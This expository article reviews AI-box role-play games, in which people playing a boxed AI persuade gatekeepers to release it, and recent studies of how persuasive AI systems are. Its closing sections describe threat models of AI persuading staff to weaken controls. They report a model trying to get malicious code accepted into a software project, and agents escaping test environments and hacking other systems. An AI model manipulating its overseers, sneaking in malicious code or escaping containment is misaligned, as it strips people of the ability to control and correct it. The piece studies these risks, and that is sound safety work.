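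Shulman's decision to let the AI out is poor evidence that an AI player can overcome a large stake. He said afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the money and mainly wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He didn't think Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to hold out, such as money or status.

### Tuxedage's six games

A LessWrong user called Tuxedage played six games in 2013, five of them as the AI. In January he lost to the gatekeeper MixedNuts after five hours. In September he played gatekeeper, and his opponent gave up after 80 minutes. He then played the AI against SoundLogic, who had won every previous game as gatekeeper and put Tuxedage's chances at no more than 10%. SoundLogic let him out and lost $40.

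That game used Tuxedage's own rules, which required the gatekeeper to engage with the AI's arguments instead of typing "k" after each one. This removed the gatekeeper's easiest defence, so the result isn't quite comparable with Yudkowsky's.

Many people then asked to play Tuxedage, and he accepted the two highest bidders. The price was $300, or $750 if he won. He thought he had a 90% chance of winning one game and an 85% chance of winning the other, but he lost both. He later got out once more, against an anonymous gatekeeper. His published record of three wins and three losses includes his win as gatekeeper, so he got out in two of his five games as the AI.

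Like Yudkowsky, Tuxedage lost when the most money was at stake. But his two paying opponents had other advantages. One, Alexei, had negotiated a rule that let the gatekeeper decide what was true in the fictional world, and believed he would have lost without it. The other thought he might well have given in if Tuxedage hadn't written so much about his earlier games. If so, preparation can help a gatekeeper, and a laboratory could prepare its guards much more thoroughly than a few forum posts would.

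Both gatekeepers were impressed even though they had won. Alexei thought Tuxedage would beat the average person 80% of the time, and the other gatekeeper said 90%. Tuxedage wondered whether they were just rationalising the $300 each had paid to play.

Tuxedage published none of his transcripts, but MixedNuts read the log of SoundLogic's game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Alexei did the same for the other paying gatekeeper's game. These checks are better evidence than the players' word alone, although both MixedNuts and Alexei had played against Tuxedage themselves.

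Somebody later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision to open the box. He replied, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." A real guard who changed his mind at that point would already have released the AI.

### A memory of Corwin's games

Corwin's series was evidently not well known by 2013. Tuxedage wrote in the comments on his post that year, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, that as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI. Another commenter vaguely remembered a series of games in which one person had played several kinds of AI. The commenter recalled that everyone except a fundamentalist Christian woman had released the AI, and that the unfriendly AIs had got out faster on average. A third commenter thought these were the games in Corwin's SL4 post and linked to it.

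If both readers were right, Corwin's release rate was far higher than Yudkowsky's or Tuxedage's. But the first reader called this memory "extremely fallible" and said the player might have made it all up, and the second only suggested a match.

### A game with a public transcript

pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, described a release and published the logs. A stretch is missing because pinkgothic forgot to record the game and the gatekeeper's own log has a gap, so the two players reconstructed that part from memory soon afterwards.

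pinkgothic was an experienced online role-player who expected to lose and had nothing at stake except the novelty. The gatekeeper had given the AI player a 0% chance, since he meant to keep the AI in "by any means". They used Tuxedage's rules and a scenario in which the gatekeeper headed the project and his staff trusted him to judge whether the AI was dangerous. He threw himself into the part. pinkgothic thought this had made it hard for him to step out of character, which is a reason to suspect that role-playing can make a release more likely.

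Readers reacted much as Yudkowsky had predicted when he refused to publish his own logs. One said he would never have done what this gatekeeper did if he were worried about an unfriendly AI, but he found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would let a real AI out. Another still didn't believe the result but accepted that it seemed genuine. So publication helped with the suspicion that such games are made up, even if it didn't persuade readers that they would have given in themselves.

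### One more release, and two refusals

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how a user called Datawitch let out Ra, who was playing the AI, after about four hours. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to anyone short of a superintelligence. No money was at stake, the players hadn't announced the game in advance, and they lived together, so Ra knew the gatekeeper far better than a stranger would. They kept the conversation private, and Datawitch said the game would have gone differently if they had expected other people to read it.

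Gatekeepers also won games that people wrote up. A LessWrong user called Double advertised for an opponent and accepted the first of many applicants, DaemonicSigil. Double eventually gave up. A witness followed the game, but Double's account quotes only parts of it.

Another AI player reported failing to get out but obtaining the medical databases of the top 500 US hospitals and live video from people's phones, and getting nanobots released into the atmosphere. Under Yudkowsky's rules, this still counts as a win for the gatekeeper, though in real life it would be a catastrophe.

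### Why the results don't add up to a rate

Across Yudkowsky's five games, Tuxedage's six and the four others, the AI got out in seven of 15, or about 47%. These are only the games that somebody chose to describe, so that figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often AI players win.

Gatekeepers who win as expected have little to write about. One commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had never reported a "predictable" win. Another mentioned years later that they had easily beaten a friend. SoundLogic's earlier victories aren't among the 15 games either. Adding 35 unreported gatekeeper wins would lower the AI's share of wins from 47% to 14%. Some gatekeepers who released the AI may also have been too embarrassed to report it, but nobody knows how many games of either kind are missing.

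An AI player can also keep trying. DaemonicSigil guessed that Double's approach would work on 15% of LessWrong readers. At that rate, six more games would have given Double a 62% chance of at least one release, and a post about a success might have attracted more attention than the failures. Double had considered doing this but decided against it.

Even the list of AI victories contains errors. A reader of pinkgothic's post recalled that the AI player had won the game in an earlier published log, but someone who appears to have been that player replied that the approach had never won.

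Even if every game were reported, the average release rate would combine very different games. Datawitch played against a housemate with no money at stake, while Alexei played for hundreds of dollars under a rule designed to protect him, so there is no reason to expect the same release rate for both.

Several readers of Datawitch's account offered to play gatekeeper for money. One would stake at least $10,000 against $1,000, a good bet for an AI player who expects to win more than one game in 11. He suspected that gatekeepers who lose don't really care about keeping the AI in. He may be right, but Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers were just as confident before they lost, though they had less money at stake.

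### Persuasion by real AI systems

Researchers have since measured how well actual AI systems persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They published their plans before collecting the data, so they couldn't simply leave out failures.

In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers assigned the partners at random and had a control group chat with an AI about something non-political, to measure how much people's answers change without persuasion. Corwin's series had no control group, so nobody knows how many of his gatekeepers would have opened the box after a conversation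 in which no one tried to persuade them.

The AI moved people by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, and every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
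| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but these debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The experiments also address a weakness of Corwin's series, in which he always played the AI. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. If the same is true when the person being persuaded is guarding an AI, a laboratory can't take much comfort from the possibility that Corwin or Yudkowsky was unusually persuasive.

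Gatekeepers start out opposed to opening the box, so the closest comparison is with people who initially disagreed with a proposal. Just under half of them (48%) ended up supporting the proposal after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. A laboratory could impose the same limits on a boxed AI, but it would still be about as persuasive as a skilled human, and humans playing the AI have sometimes persuaded the gatekeeper to let them out.

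In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and four and a half months after the donation experiment, its effect on a new gift was undetectable. The fading matters a great deal in politics but less for an AI box, because a guard only has to open it once.

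None of this tests a guard whose job is to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking to an AI, and didn't warn them to resist it. Participants moved a slider or gave away part of a £1 bonus, which put no one's career at risk. An average shift of 13 points can't be converted into a chance of release, because a guard can become much more sympathetic to the AI and still refuse to let it out.

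Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people answer quiz questions for money, so they had something to lose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded them more effectively than paid humans did, whether it was arguing for right or wrong answers. People became less compliant over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. That is mildly encouraging for guards, provided that they haven't already let the AI out by then.

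### Eight weeks of hints

A boxed AI might try to persuade its keepers gradually while helping them with other things, instead of arguing openly for its release. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something similar on 3,160 people, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

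The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the hints produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

Few users saw the hints often, and four in ten in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimated that even among users who got a persuasive mention because of the secret instructions, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users with more openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded.

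An AI-box game is much closer to the open conversation, because the gatekeeper has agreed to listen and both players know what the AI wants. The weak result for hints is therefore little reason to doubt Corwin's releases. That result does suggest that a laboratory would be safer if its staff used a boxed AI for narrow tasks and never talked to it about release. However, Velez and colleagues restrained their chatbot to avoid suspicion, and an AI with its own reasons to get out might be more persistent.

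### AI against a guard

Other recent work is about protecting people from a persuasive AI. *LLM Wardens* (2026) examines third-party oversight of conversations to mitigate adversarial persuasion. The gatekeeper in a standard AI-box game has no such help.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) that researchers have acknowledged the threat AI persuasion poses to human control but have not yet studied it systematically. They examine five scenarios in which an AI persuades people to weaken the controls on AI, including staff at the laboratories that build it. They also cite an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people on an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Deciding what goes into a program resembles the guard's role in Corwin's games, but these people hadn't agreed to take part in a game.

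An AI may not need to persuade a guard to get out. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.
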